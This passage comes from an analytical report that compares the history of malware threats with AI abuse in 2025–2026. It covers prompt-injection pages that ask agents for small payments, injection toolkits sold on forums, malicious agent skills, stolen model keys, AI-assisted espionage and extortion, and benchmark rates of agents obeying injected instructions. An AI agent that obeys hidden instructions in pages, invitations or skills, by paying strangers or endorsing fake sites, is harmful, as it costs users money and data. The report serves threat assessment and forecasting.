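At the end of January 2014, malicious macros came back, but the new ones didn't copy themselves. A typical document displayed a blurred report of a transaction, with an arrow pointing to the button that would turn macros on. *VBA is not dead!* (Szappanos, 2014) found that if the reader clicked the button, the macro downloaded other malware, including programs related to Zeus, a kit for stealing bank passwords. By November criminals were using the same trick to install ransomware. Five years later the operators of Emotet, which began as a program for robbing bank accounts, were sending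 hundreds of thousands of emails a day with malicious macros, according to *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019).

The usual explanation for the lull is that Microsoft stopped macros from running by default, but the sources disagree about when. Szappanos dates the change to Office 2007, while Lagadec says Office had disabled macros without a trusted signature since Office 2000. The earlier date fits better, because Szappanos says macro viruses declined from 2001. Lagadec dates the lull from 2004 to 2013 and says changes to Office used to take two or three years to reach most users.

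During those years attackers preferred documents that exploited flaws in Office and so needed less help from the reader. Office 2010 made such flaws harder to exploit by opening suspect documents in a protected mode. It also let readers turn on macros with a single click after they had seen the document. Attackers therefore had a reason to move away from exploits and an easier way to use macros, the older method, and they already had ways to make money from infected computers.

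That account is persuasive, but chance may have played a part. Perhaps one criminal tried an old trick, and others copied it when it worked. Of the 74 documents Szappanos examined, 60 belonged to one group, and their hidden details suggested that a single source had been revising the same file since 3 January.

### All the cases together

The table adds these cases to the ones from sections 5 and 6. A question mark marks a doubtful date. The delay runs from the first demonstration to the first serious harm, or to 2026 if there has been none.

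| Threat | First demonstration | First nuisance wave | First serious harm | Delay in years | Change just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading programs | 1971 | About 1987 | 1999 | 28 | Email in most offices |
| Password-stealing malware | By 1996? | About 2000 | 2006? | 10? | Markets for stolen cards and passwords |
| Hiring out infected computers | 2003 | 2003 | By 2010 | Up to 7 | Services that paid for installations |
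| Ransomware | 1989 | None | 2013 | 24 | Vouchers and bitcoin |
| Sabotage of machinery | 2007 | None | By 2010 | Up to 3 | Governments' wish to slow Iran's nuclear programme |
| Hijacked household devices | 2012 | 2014–2016 | 2016 | 4 | Many more cheap devices online |
| Phishing | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | About 2004? | 10? | Online banking |
| SQL injection | 1998 | About 2000? | 2004 | 6 | Markets for stolen cards |
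| Malicious code in web pages | 2005? | 2005 | 2018? | 13? | Chip cards, which pushed card theft online |
| Phone malware that takes money | 2006 | 2006? | About 2010? | 4? | Many more smartphones and apps |
| Office macros used for theft | 1995 | 1995–2001 | 2014 | 19 | One-click macros, harder exploits |
| Bluetooth phone worms | 2004 | 2004–2006 | None | 22 so far | None |
| Catastrophic attack on infrastructure | 1997? | 1994–1998 | None | 29 so far | None |

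The last two delays could end at any time, or they may never end. In 2010 an analyst might well have grouped macros with them as a threat that had not materialized, at least for theft.

### Did the nuisances give any warning?

For most of these threats, nobody recorded what share of attacks were nuisances, so there is little to test. The main exceptions are ransomware and macros. Nothing about the common malware of 2010 suggested that ransomware was coming, as section 5 showed. Chantry (2014) reports that macros' share of malicious documents rose from about 6 per cent in June 2014 to 28 per cent in July. That rise came five months after the new macros first appeared, so someone watching the shares would have noticed the change late.

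Two cases are too few to show whether the mix of attacks gives advance warning. Even if it did so half the time, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no warning in either case.

A rise in nuisances could also be a false alarm. Malicious phone programs multiplied about as quickly as early PC viruses had, but the phone worms still died out. Teenagers broke into Pentagon computers in the 1990s, and no catastrophe followed. Attacks that happen every day are a poor way to predict when a major one is coming, although a 2022 guide for US public safety agencies, which Skinner describes, lists daily attacks and smaller incidents among the things that may precede one.

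The changes in the last column did somewhat better. In six of the 11 threats that turned serious, the change just before was a new or better way of making money from access. In three it was wider deployment. Following Geddes, though, we have to look for the same changes in the failures. Both failures also had wider deployment, as phones reached billions of people and utilities came to depend on computers, without the predicted disasters. Neither had a good way of making money from access, so that change separates the serious threats from the failures better than wider deployment does.

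It is still not enough by itself, since ransomware stayed small in the E-Gold years, and states attack without it.

New permissions are harder to judge because macros are the only clear example. Word documents gained the ability to run programs in the mid-1990s, and the Concept virus soon followed. Microsoft then disabled most of that ability by default, and macro viruses nearly disappeared. They returned when users could restore the ability with a single click. Companies make a similar change when they alter what an AI agent may do without asking.

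### The trouble with hindsight

The added cases were also chosen with hindsight. The electronic Pearl Harbor is famous largely because it didn't happen. A list that combines well-known disasters with well-known failed predictions isn't a fair sample, and the proportion of each depends on how long one looks for it. The 11 rows out of 13 are therefore not evidence that 85 per cent of threats become serious.

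A fairer method would start with forecasts recorded at the time, such as those in Elon University's database, and follow up a random selection. Even that wouldn't help much with so few cases, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case selection techniques in case study research*. Suppose a quantity is evenly spread between 0 and 1, so its true average is 0.5. If we drew many random samples of five, about one in 20 would have an average below 0.25 or above 0.75.

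*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, says that disputes often stall over the right frame of comparison. A reference class of every technique that somebody demonstrated would include ransomware and Stuxnet, which are among the most harmful cases, but a class limited to techniques that had a wave of nuisances would leave them out.

The rows also overlap. Melissa was both an email worm and a macro virus. Zeus connects the rows on password theft, paid installations, ransomware and macros. The trade in stolen cards and passwords underlies at least four rows. The rows may cover only five or six separate histories, and much of cash-out's apparent success as a warning sign comes from one development, the growth of an online criminal market.

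Claims that need only one example hold up much better. The Bluetooth worms are enough to refute the idea that a wave of nuisances always leads to serious harm. Stuxnet refutes the idea that serious harm comes only after such a wave, and so does business email compromise, which grew out of other frauds. Neither conclusion depends on the choice of other rows, but the typical delay does, and so does the advantage of cash-out over deployment, which is at best a reasonable guess.

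The last column is also weak evidence because something is always changing in computing, and anyone who already knows when an attack became serious can find a change that came shortly before. Forecasts that named the change in advance are better evidence. Hypponen named the phone's billing system in 2006, and CSIS named war and Iran in 2020. O'Donnell named the Mac's market share but got the timing wrong. People tend to remember the forecasts that came true, so even these three probably make prediction look easier than it was.

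## Check the pattern against AI abuse in 2025 and 2026

In the older cases, a wave of nuisances was a poor warning of serious attacks, and a new way to make money from access was a somewhat better warning. The events of 2025 and 2026 provide a first check of whether this holds for AI. News reports often mix attacks on AI agents with attacks in which people use AI against somebody else, but the two need separate treatment. Researchers have found many attempts to attack AI agents but few confirmed losses, while people using AI to attack others have already done serious damage.

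### Pages that ask agents to pay

The cryptocurrency pages from section 1 are among the clearest attempts so far to take money from agents. Zscaler found a site that posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its keywords pushed it up the search results, so an agent looking for help with a coding error might land on it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the fix. The agent could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and would get a fake licence key. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites.

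Zscaler tested the trick on an agent that could browse and pay without a spending limit, though no real money was involved. It ran the agent on 26 language models, and four paid: two of Google's Gemini models and two of Meta's Llama models. That is 15 per cent of models, compared with the 1.6 per cent of runs in which models obeyed the web injections in section 2. The rates aren't strictly comparable, but a higher rate here makes sense because buying a licence looks like part of fixing the code, while most web injections ask for something unrelated to the user's request.

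Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the one listed on the page, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier attacks. Human visitors could also see the payment demand, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that lists "financial losses" among the results of the two campaigns Zscaler described, but Zscaler reported only attempts. A researcher who counted thefts from such a database without checking the original reports would wrongly include this entry.

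A Zscaler research director suggests in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that attackers demand only $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Such small sums also make it hard for an attacker to earn a living. Making $150 takes 50 payments of $3. If 15 per cent of agents obeyed, more than 300 agents with permission to pay would have to visit the page, and agents in ordinary use probably have stricter limits than Zscaler's did. Each theft would be a nuisance by the definition in section 1, but many thousands of them would add up to a serious loss.

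The other campaign Zscaler described used a fake version of a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the official address. When the test included the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and a different model accepted it when it appeared alone. A person who trusted the agent's recommendation would bear the loss and might never learn that an injection had caused it.

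### Injection tools for sale

In mid-2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described criminals on closed forums selling programs that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. The calendar invitations are the most worrying, because some calendars add them before anyone accepts. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the hidden instructions without the user doing anything. The web scans in section 2 could not have found this kind of attack.

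The tools are still rough. In one sample PDF, the instruction to send out spreadsheets sits in a part of the file that an agent may never read. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals send such emails regularly or on a large scale. An advertisement for a $150-a-month tool shows that the seller expects customers. That is weaker evidence than a victim, but it's a better sign of criminal intent than many more jokes in web pages, because pranksters are unlikely to pay that much.

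Proofpoint also speculates that criminals have been slow to switch because they have little incentive to change their methods while attacks on people work so well. This matches the comparison in section 4, where thieves move to a new target only once it pays better than what they already do.

Criminals are talking about the subject more. The security company Bitsight followed posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting models to tools rose by 67 per cent.

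But forum talk is a poor measure of crime. In the same study, mentions of ransomware fell by 49 per cent, while ransomware attacks kept growing over much of the same period, according to the security company ESET (2026). Bitsight thinks police action and moves to private channels explain part of the fall. The 67 per cent rise in talk about agents could therefore accompany almost any change in attacks on them.

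### Malicious add-ons

Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that anyone can publish. A malicious skill is partly an injection and partly ordinary malware. Between March and May 2026, ESET analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories and found that 25,000 were suspicious and more than 3,000 were malicious. Some malicious skills used well-known hacking tools, including one that steals passwords from Windows computers.

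The malicious total had risen from about 600, according to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*. That fivefold rise is less alarming because the number of public skills grew faster, rising 13-fold since the start of the year from about 60,000, according to Tech Edition's *ESET commits €40 million to AI security*. If all 600 malicious skills already existed in January, the malicious share fell from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The fall is uncertain because the two counts may not start on the same date, but there is no evidence here that the average skill became more dangerous.

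The size of the problem depends heavily on the definition. *Technical Report* (2026), a separate study of 3,984 skills, confirmed 76 malicious payloads, or 1.9 per cent, nearly six times ESET's share of about a third of one per cent. It also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4 per cent of the skills. Most of those issues were presumably careless mistakes by honest programmers.

None of these figures measures the number of victims. A given skill may have no installs, and Palmer notes that some openly malicious skills are offered to attackers for their own use. Those skills should be classified as attackers' use of AI, even though they are included in the same total.

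Criminals can also use AI add-ons as new bait in an existing malware operation. Pogorelec describes a campaign that spread malware through about 7,600 fake GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons or connectors for AI agents, and the rest used other bait. The criminals already had malware and a way to distribute it, and they added a subject that many programmers were searching for.

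### Stolen models and stolen keys

Other thieves want to use the AI model itself. Running a large model is expensive, so criminals look for model servers left open to the internet. They also steal API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's paid AI account. The owner gets the bill and any ban from the provider. The thief doesn't need to trick an agent, so this isn't prompt injection.

Symantec, another security company, caught one such operation in the summer of 2026 with a decoy server. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the operators sent their complete instructions to what they thought was a stranger's unprotected model. The model was supposed to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy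 recorded the instructions without running any of them, so the case is strong evidence of what the operators wanted but doesn't show what they achieved elsewhere.

In June, Sysdig had described a similar attacker who ran a hacking tool through an exposed server. About 175,000 servers of that type were open to the internet. They appeal to attackers because nobody meters their use, and the tool makes hundreds of calls to a model in each attack.

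Most visitors to decoys do much less. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests, mostly from programs checking what was on the server, looking for exposed settings or trying stolen keys. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) reports that 14 decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what was there, and only 6 per cent of the addresses ever sent a prompt for a model to answer. The decoys in section 3 also drew a few dangerous visitors and many more that were only looking around.

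A market in stolen access already exists. Pogorelec describes an automated hacking tool whose buyers paste in stolen keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data released in August 2026 from 5,871 infected computers. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens, which let a thief into an account without the password.

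This is also the abuse with the strongest evidence of real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief can use such a key directly, like the passwords that ILOVEYOU's author wanted for free internet access and those that teenagers took from AOL's customers. Theft of this kind could start early because thieves didn't have to turn what they stole into money, which is the hardest step.

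Attackers can also break into AI products through ordinary programming mistakes. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists known attacks on flaws in AI gateways, agents and tools for automating work. Such an attack could hurt an agent's owner as badly as an injection could, but the software's maker can fix the flaw in the usual way.

Confirmed harm from tricking an agent is still hard to find. In section 1, the Instagram takeovers hurt people but involved no hidden instruction, and the attack on Cline began with a planted instruction but did little damage.

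### What 832 banned accounts show

AI companies have a much better view of people who use their models to attack others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so these accounts are a non-random subset of those banned that year. The selection probably left out people who tried one forbidden request and gave up. It also left out anyone Anthropic failed to notice and everyone who used a different company's model.

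Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Anthropic wanted the score to pick up both a beginner who builds a dangerous program by accident and a determined criminal with no known victim.

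Adding the parts of the score together is reasonable for a company deciding whom to investigate. But the total combines the attacker's aim and ability with potential and actual harm, so an account can score fairly high without having hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Chance can't plausibly explain this increase, which is more than six standard errors if the two periods had similar numbers of accounts. Better detection is more plausible, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed.

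The odds that an account scored medium or higher rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, the formula from section 3 implies that Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at detecting these accounts, relative to low-risk ones, in six months. That could have happened, since Anthropic was building detectors for these users, but a smaller improvement together with a real change in behaviour seems more likely.

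The models also improved during the year. Since the score includes the model's contribution, the same person with the same plan might have scored higher in February 2026 than in May 2025 because Claude had become more useful. That would be an increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that more dangerous people had started using Claude. Most of the movement was from low to medium, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't describe a group of highly capable criminals.

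Requests shifted slightly from preparing attacks towards carrying them out. Requests for help finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent, and those for automatically copying data out rose by 6.2 per cent, while requests for building attack tools fell by 12 per cent. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year.

Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and this technique distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because Anthropic scored both techniques and people and treats this technique as especially harmful.

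Writing malware was far more common, with 560 accounts, but it did little to distinguish dangerous accounts from the rest. The highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used the most common techniques about equally often. The person with the maximum score of 100 ran a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The campaign was unusual because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and ran them largely by itself. An analyst with only a table of common techniques would have had no reason to pick it out.

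### Spies, extortionists and a planned mass attack

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers some of the most serious activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new. They can show what is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

In one espionage case, Anthropic connects the operator with Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with the Russian state. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole emails and drone technology, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security software recognised a piece of the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer recognised it.

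That last step matters because attackers once had to build new tools themselves each time defenders learned to recognise the old ones. If a model can do the rebuilding, defenders benefit less from each discovery. The operation's purpose, however, was ordinary wartime spying, and the operator would have wanted the same information without AI.

The extortion case involves several suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. Another associate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work.

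ShinyHunters, too, had stolen data and demanded money before AI was involved, so it already had a way to profit from intrusions. AI let the associates work faster and understand unfamiliar systems. Nobody knows how many of the victims they would have reached without it, and a company that sells the model isn't a neutral judge of how much difference it made.

Outside evidence helps with that last doubt. Independent researchers had disputed Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure because it contained no technical traces others could check. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a later case with a forensic record. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person using AI broke into nine Mexican government agencies. A few years earlier, it would have been remarkable for one person to breach that many.

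In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first case in which the group believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a method of attacking a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Several criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It bypassed the second step of login, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular tool for managing computers, but an attacker would still have needed a valid password.

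Part of Google's evidence is that the program had textbook formatting, a great many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating, all typical of a language model. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error of a kind that models find more easily than conventional scanners do. It has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the program. Google also worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. The criminals had an advanced capability, but there are no known victims.

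### Twice as many flaws, about the same share exploited

If AI were giving attackers many new ways in, records of software flaws should show it. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. A public tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

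Attackers exploited flaws found with AI no more often than other flaws. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws whose discovery VulnCheck could attribute to AI, or 1.3 per cent. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that, for now, AI helps those looking for flaws more than those exploiting them.

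However, a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. If attackers had exploited 1.4 per cent of flaws in both years, the number exploited would have risen from about 670 to 1,400, but VulnCheck's data suggest a much smaller rise. The Next Web reports that the number of known exploited flaws grew by 10 per cent from one half-year to the next, while the number published grew by 45 per cent. The exploited share had been as high as 2.7 per cent in late 2023. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

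Google's findings are less reassuring. The company found that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100 per cent, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The two companies may be counting different things. Until somebody reconciles their counts, the safest conclusion is that exploitation has grown at least slightly and at most doubled.

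Exploitation might lag behind discovery because attackers weren't short of flaws. They already ignored more than 97 per cent of those published. A gang needs one flaw that works on many valuable targets and the time to use it. The MOVEit flaw (section 6) exposed more than 2,000 organisations but adds only one to a count of exploited flaws.

These counts also exclude break-ins that need no new flaw. The spies and extortionists in Anthropic's cases relied heavily on stolen logins and tricking people into granting access. AI can make that work easier without adding to VulnCheck's total.

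Other observers also see AI mostly speeding up familiar crimes. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers, like other users, mostly use language models for research and for solving technical problems. Rapid7 (2026) concludes that AI reduces the effort involved and lets more people take part, but doesn't replace the criminals.

Adoption looks slow on the forums too. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes users who know too little to make much use of AI. But since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with specialists who can run AI for others. A well-funded gang may therefore be able to do more than the average forum member's skill suggests.

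### Which of the old changes are present

Section 7 compared the changes that came shortly before older threats turned serious. The same changes can be looked for now.

| Earlier change | Attacks on AI agents | Attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wider deployment | Yes. Public skills grew 13-fold in a few months | Yes. Attackers use paid, stolen and freely downloadable models |
| A way to make money from access | Partly. Known payment pages ask for small sums, but stolen data has buyers | Yes. Extortion and the card trade are older than AI |
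| Tools for sale | Beginning, at about $150 a month | Yes, including tools that run on stolen keys |
| A strong motive other than money | Little public evidence | Yes. War in Ukraine |

Attackers' use of AI shows every change in the table, and serious harm has followed without a long period of pranks first. Spies and extortionists adopted a new tool for work they were already doing, much as the Gameover Zeus gang moved from bank theft to ransomware. This supports the view that motives and existing criminal markets are better guides to serious abuse than the most common kind of abuse is. The support is limited, because anyone choosing which changes to list in 2026 already knows about the break-ins.

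Fewer of these changes have happened for attacks on agents. Ransomware had to wait for a good way to collect large payments, but a thief who hijacks a company's agent today can already ask for cryptocurrency, sell the data or threaten to publish it. Thieves still lack a large supply of agents that have valuable permissions, obey strangers and act without asking anybody. As long as that supply is small, deceiving employees remains more profitable.

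That obstacle could disappear faster than the one that delayed ransomware, because companies are creating the missing agents themselves whenever they let an agent pay invoices without approval.

The technique has been public since 2022, so the delay so far is about four years. Some of the threats in section 7's table turned serious in that time, and others took more than twenty. The absence of a large confirmed theft by December 2026 is therefore to be expected whether or not one eventually happens.

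### Where AI differs from the older technologies

Long before AI, criminals who lacked technical skill could buy malware kits such as Zeus. But a kit performs only the steps its author planned, so its buyer gets stuck when the victim's system differs from what the author expected. A language model can read an unfamiliar system and suggest what to do next. In the study of banned accounts, people's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score.

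This kind of help is also cheap. Pogorelec found a reseller offering one Chinese model at about 5 cents per million input tokens, compared with an official price of $1.12. Section 4 described crime as dull work that many people abandon. Handing that work to a model removes boredom as a limit on how much crime a small group can carry out.

Agents also spread faster than earlier targets did. Smartphones took years to reach most people, and changes to Microsoft Office took two or three years to reach most users. Public skills for agents grew from about 60,000 to nearly 800,000 in a few months. A company can also give every customer's agent a new permission within a day through an update. The delays may therefore be shorter for AI than in the older cases, although the number of agents worth robbing may grow more slowly than the total.

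The third difference favours defenders. A few companies run the most capable models, and they can watch for misuse, ban accounts and change a model's behaviour for everyone at once. Nobody had that kind of control over the people who wrote early viruses. ESET has found only one Android malware program that uses generative AI while it runs, and thinks the providers' safeguards are the likely reason it hasn't found more. Google disabled the accounts and other services behind that program.

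Attackers are working around this control. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that register new accounts as old ones are banned. A stolen key makes the attacker look like a paying customer. Mentions of open-weight models rose sharply on the forums Bitsight studied. Anyone can download these models and run them on a rented server, where no provider sees the requests, and some forum members remove the models' safety training. Skilled criminals who run their own models will disappear from studies like Anthropic's, so a future fall in high-risk accounts might only mean that these criminals had switched to open-weight models.

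Central control can also protect agents from injection. If a provider trains its model to resist a trick, every agent that uses the updated model benefits. But agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses until the provider reacts. Of the four models that paid in Zscaler's test, two are Gemini models, which Google can update or withdraw for all their users. The other two are open-weight Llama models, and Meta can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

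## Write a forecast and say what would change it

"Prompt injection will become a serious threat to AI agents in the next few years" is a poor forecast because nobody could ever show it to be wrong. Its author could point to a few small thefts as proof, or go on waiting if there were none. A usable forecast names the kind of attack, the size of the loss, the date and the source that will decide it. For example:

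Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will thieves use indirect prompt injection to make AI agents send them at least $1 million in a single attack or campaign? The answer is yes if a court document, a police or regulator's statement, or a report published by the victim confirms it by 31 December 2029.

This wording excludes stolen API keys, attackers who use AI against people, and chatbots that hand over an account to anyone who asks. It counts money that a bank later recovers, because recovering the money doesn't show that the attack failed. It also counts a campaign of many small payments, though at $3 each that would take more than 333,000 payments. A security company's report isn't enough to settle the question, because such reports often describe only attempts.

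The extra year allows for victims who are slow to discover or disclose a theft, as Heartland was. Some victims will never disclose a theft, so this question will somewhat understate the number of thefts. Data theft needs a separate question, with a threshold in records instead of dollars.

### A page that asks agents for money

Suppose a thief plants a payment instruction on a web page that AI agents visit 10,000 times a month. All the numbers here are invented. The thief's monthly return is

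visits × share that can pay × share of those that obey × amount per success × share the thief keeps.

If 1 per cent of the agents can pay without asking anyone, 100 visits a month come from agents the thief can rob. If 1 per cent of those obey, the thief gets one payment of $100. Victims recover half of that on average, leaving the thief $50. Running the page costs $200 a month, including the expected punishment, so the thief loses $150 a month and has no reason to continue.

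If 20 per cent of the agents can pay, the page gets 2,000 visits from those agents, 20 of them obey, and the thief keeps $1,000. The thief breaks even when 4 per cent can pay, because 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 × $50 = $200. The thief wanted the money just as much when only 1 per cent could pay, and nothing in the example affects how many people plant jokes.

The other terms can matter as much as permissions. This table changes one at a time:

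| Change from the original example | Return if 1% can pay | Return if 20% can pay | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% obey | $5 | $100 | 40% |
| 10% obey | $500 | $10,000 | 0.4% |
| Victims recover nothing | $100 | $2,000 | 2% |
| Victims recover 90% | $10 | $200 | 20% |
| The page costs $50 | $50 | $1,000 | 1% |
| The page costs $1,000 | $50 | $1,000 | 20% |

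Switching to an irreversible payment only doubles the return, because the thief was already keeping half. Better recovery can have a larger effect: raising it from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the return by four-fifths. Compliance varies most, with measurements differing by a factor of several hundred.

At 20 payments a month, a thief with one profitable page would need more than 40 years to steal $1 million. A campaign with hundreds of pages could steal that much sooner, but a forged invoice to one company's agent could do it in a single payment. A single page is mainly useful for showing when theft becomes profitable.

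### How many agents can pay

Nobody publishes the share of visiting agents that can pay without approval, so surveys of shoppers are the nearest substitute. Chain Store Age reports that in surveys for the logistics company Radial, 58 per cent of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant, but only 6 per cent had done so. Fifty-three per cent would require approval before any purchase. If those who had ordered were as cautious as everyone else, about 3 per cent of consumers would have used an assistant and be willing to let it buy without approval. Early users are probably less cautious, which would make the share higher.

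Accenture's 2026 survey gives a higher figure for willingness. According to Chain Store Age, 9 per cent of consumers would let an agent shop and complete the purchase by itself, while 32 per cent would let it choose the product but make the payment themselves. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* reports that the survey covered 25,590 people in 16 countries and that 12 per cent accepted autonomous payments. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with letting an agent pay.

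AI agents may gain access to payment cards faster than they gain permission to use them freely. In Visa's 2026 shopping index, fewer than four in ten consumers would give an agent their saved payment credentials, but that is several times the share who would let it buy without asking. If an agent has the credentials and is told to ask first, it is safe only if something outside the model enforces that instruction.

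Some of these figures are above the invented 4 per cent threshold and some are below it, but they are shares of people, and the calculation requires a share of agents. Many of the programs that visit a web page are scrapers or coding tools with no means of payment, which lowers the share. Consumer surveys also leave out companies' agents, which could raise the potential loss a great deal. For now, a reasonable guess is that at most a few per cent of agents can pay a stranger unsupervised, though that share could grow a lot.

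### How often agents obey

The best public measurements of compliance come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. It runs competitions in which people try to hijack agents, then turns the successful attacks into a benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a version with 2,679 attacks aimed at 41 harmful behaviours.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on a later version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, some of them involving unintended payments. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1 per cent of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most of the others. Anthropic's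 models ran without their special protections against injection.

A determined attacker succeeds much more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. It succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13 per cent when Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects material before the model acts on it. Real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they will attack, so these rates are close to a worst case.

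All the successful attacks without that safeguard came through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters send it requests flagged as possible hacking, and it followed the injected instructions in those cases. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The compliance rate therefore depends on the whole product, and a company can make its agent more vulnerable to these attacks by changing which model handles a request.

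Compliance can also fall quickly. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts could hijack Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of tests where the model controlled a computer screen, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. If that test used the same 14 scenarios as September's, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them without safeguards, compared with only two against Fable 5.1 in September.

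A benchmark score can change even when the model hasn't. When Opus 5 came out, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. In September, the figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent. By then Anthropic was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it had changed some test conditions.

Other tests give higher rates, partly because they include weaker models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged the results, and 15.4 per cent under a stricter automatic check. Rates also depend on how the attack reaches the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks that arrived directly in the chat, but more often when they came through tools and outside content, according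 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

If Accenture's 9 per cent is the share of agents that can pay, the page in the invented example would return $45 a month at Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1 per cent and $8,820 at *INFUSE*'s 19.6 per cent. Agents on the web run a mixture of models. If a tenth of the paying agents followed the page's instructions 19.6 per cent of the time and the rest did so 0.1 per cent of the time, the page would return about $920 a month, with 96 per cent of it coming from the weaker tenth. Improving the best models does little to discourage this kind of thief while enough people let worse models make payments.

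### From the calculation to a probability

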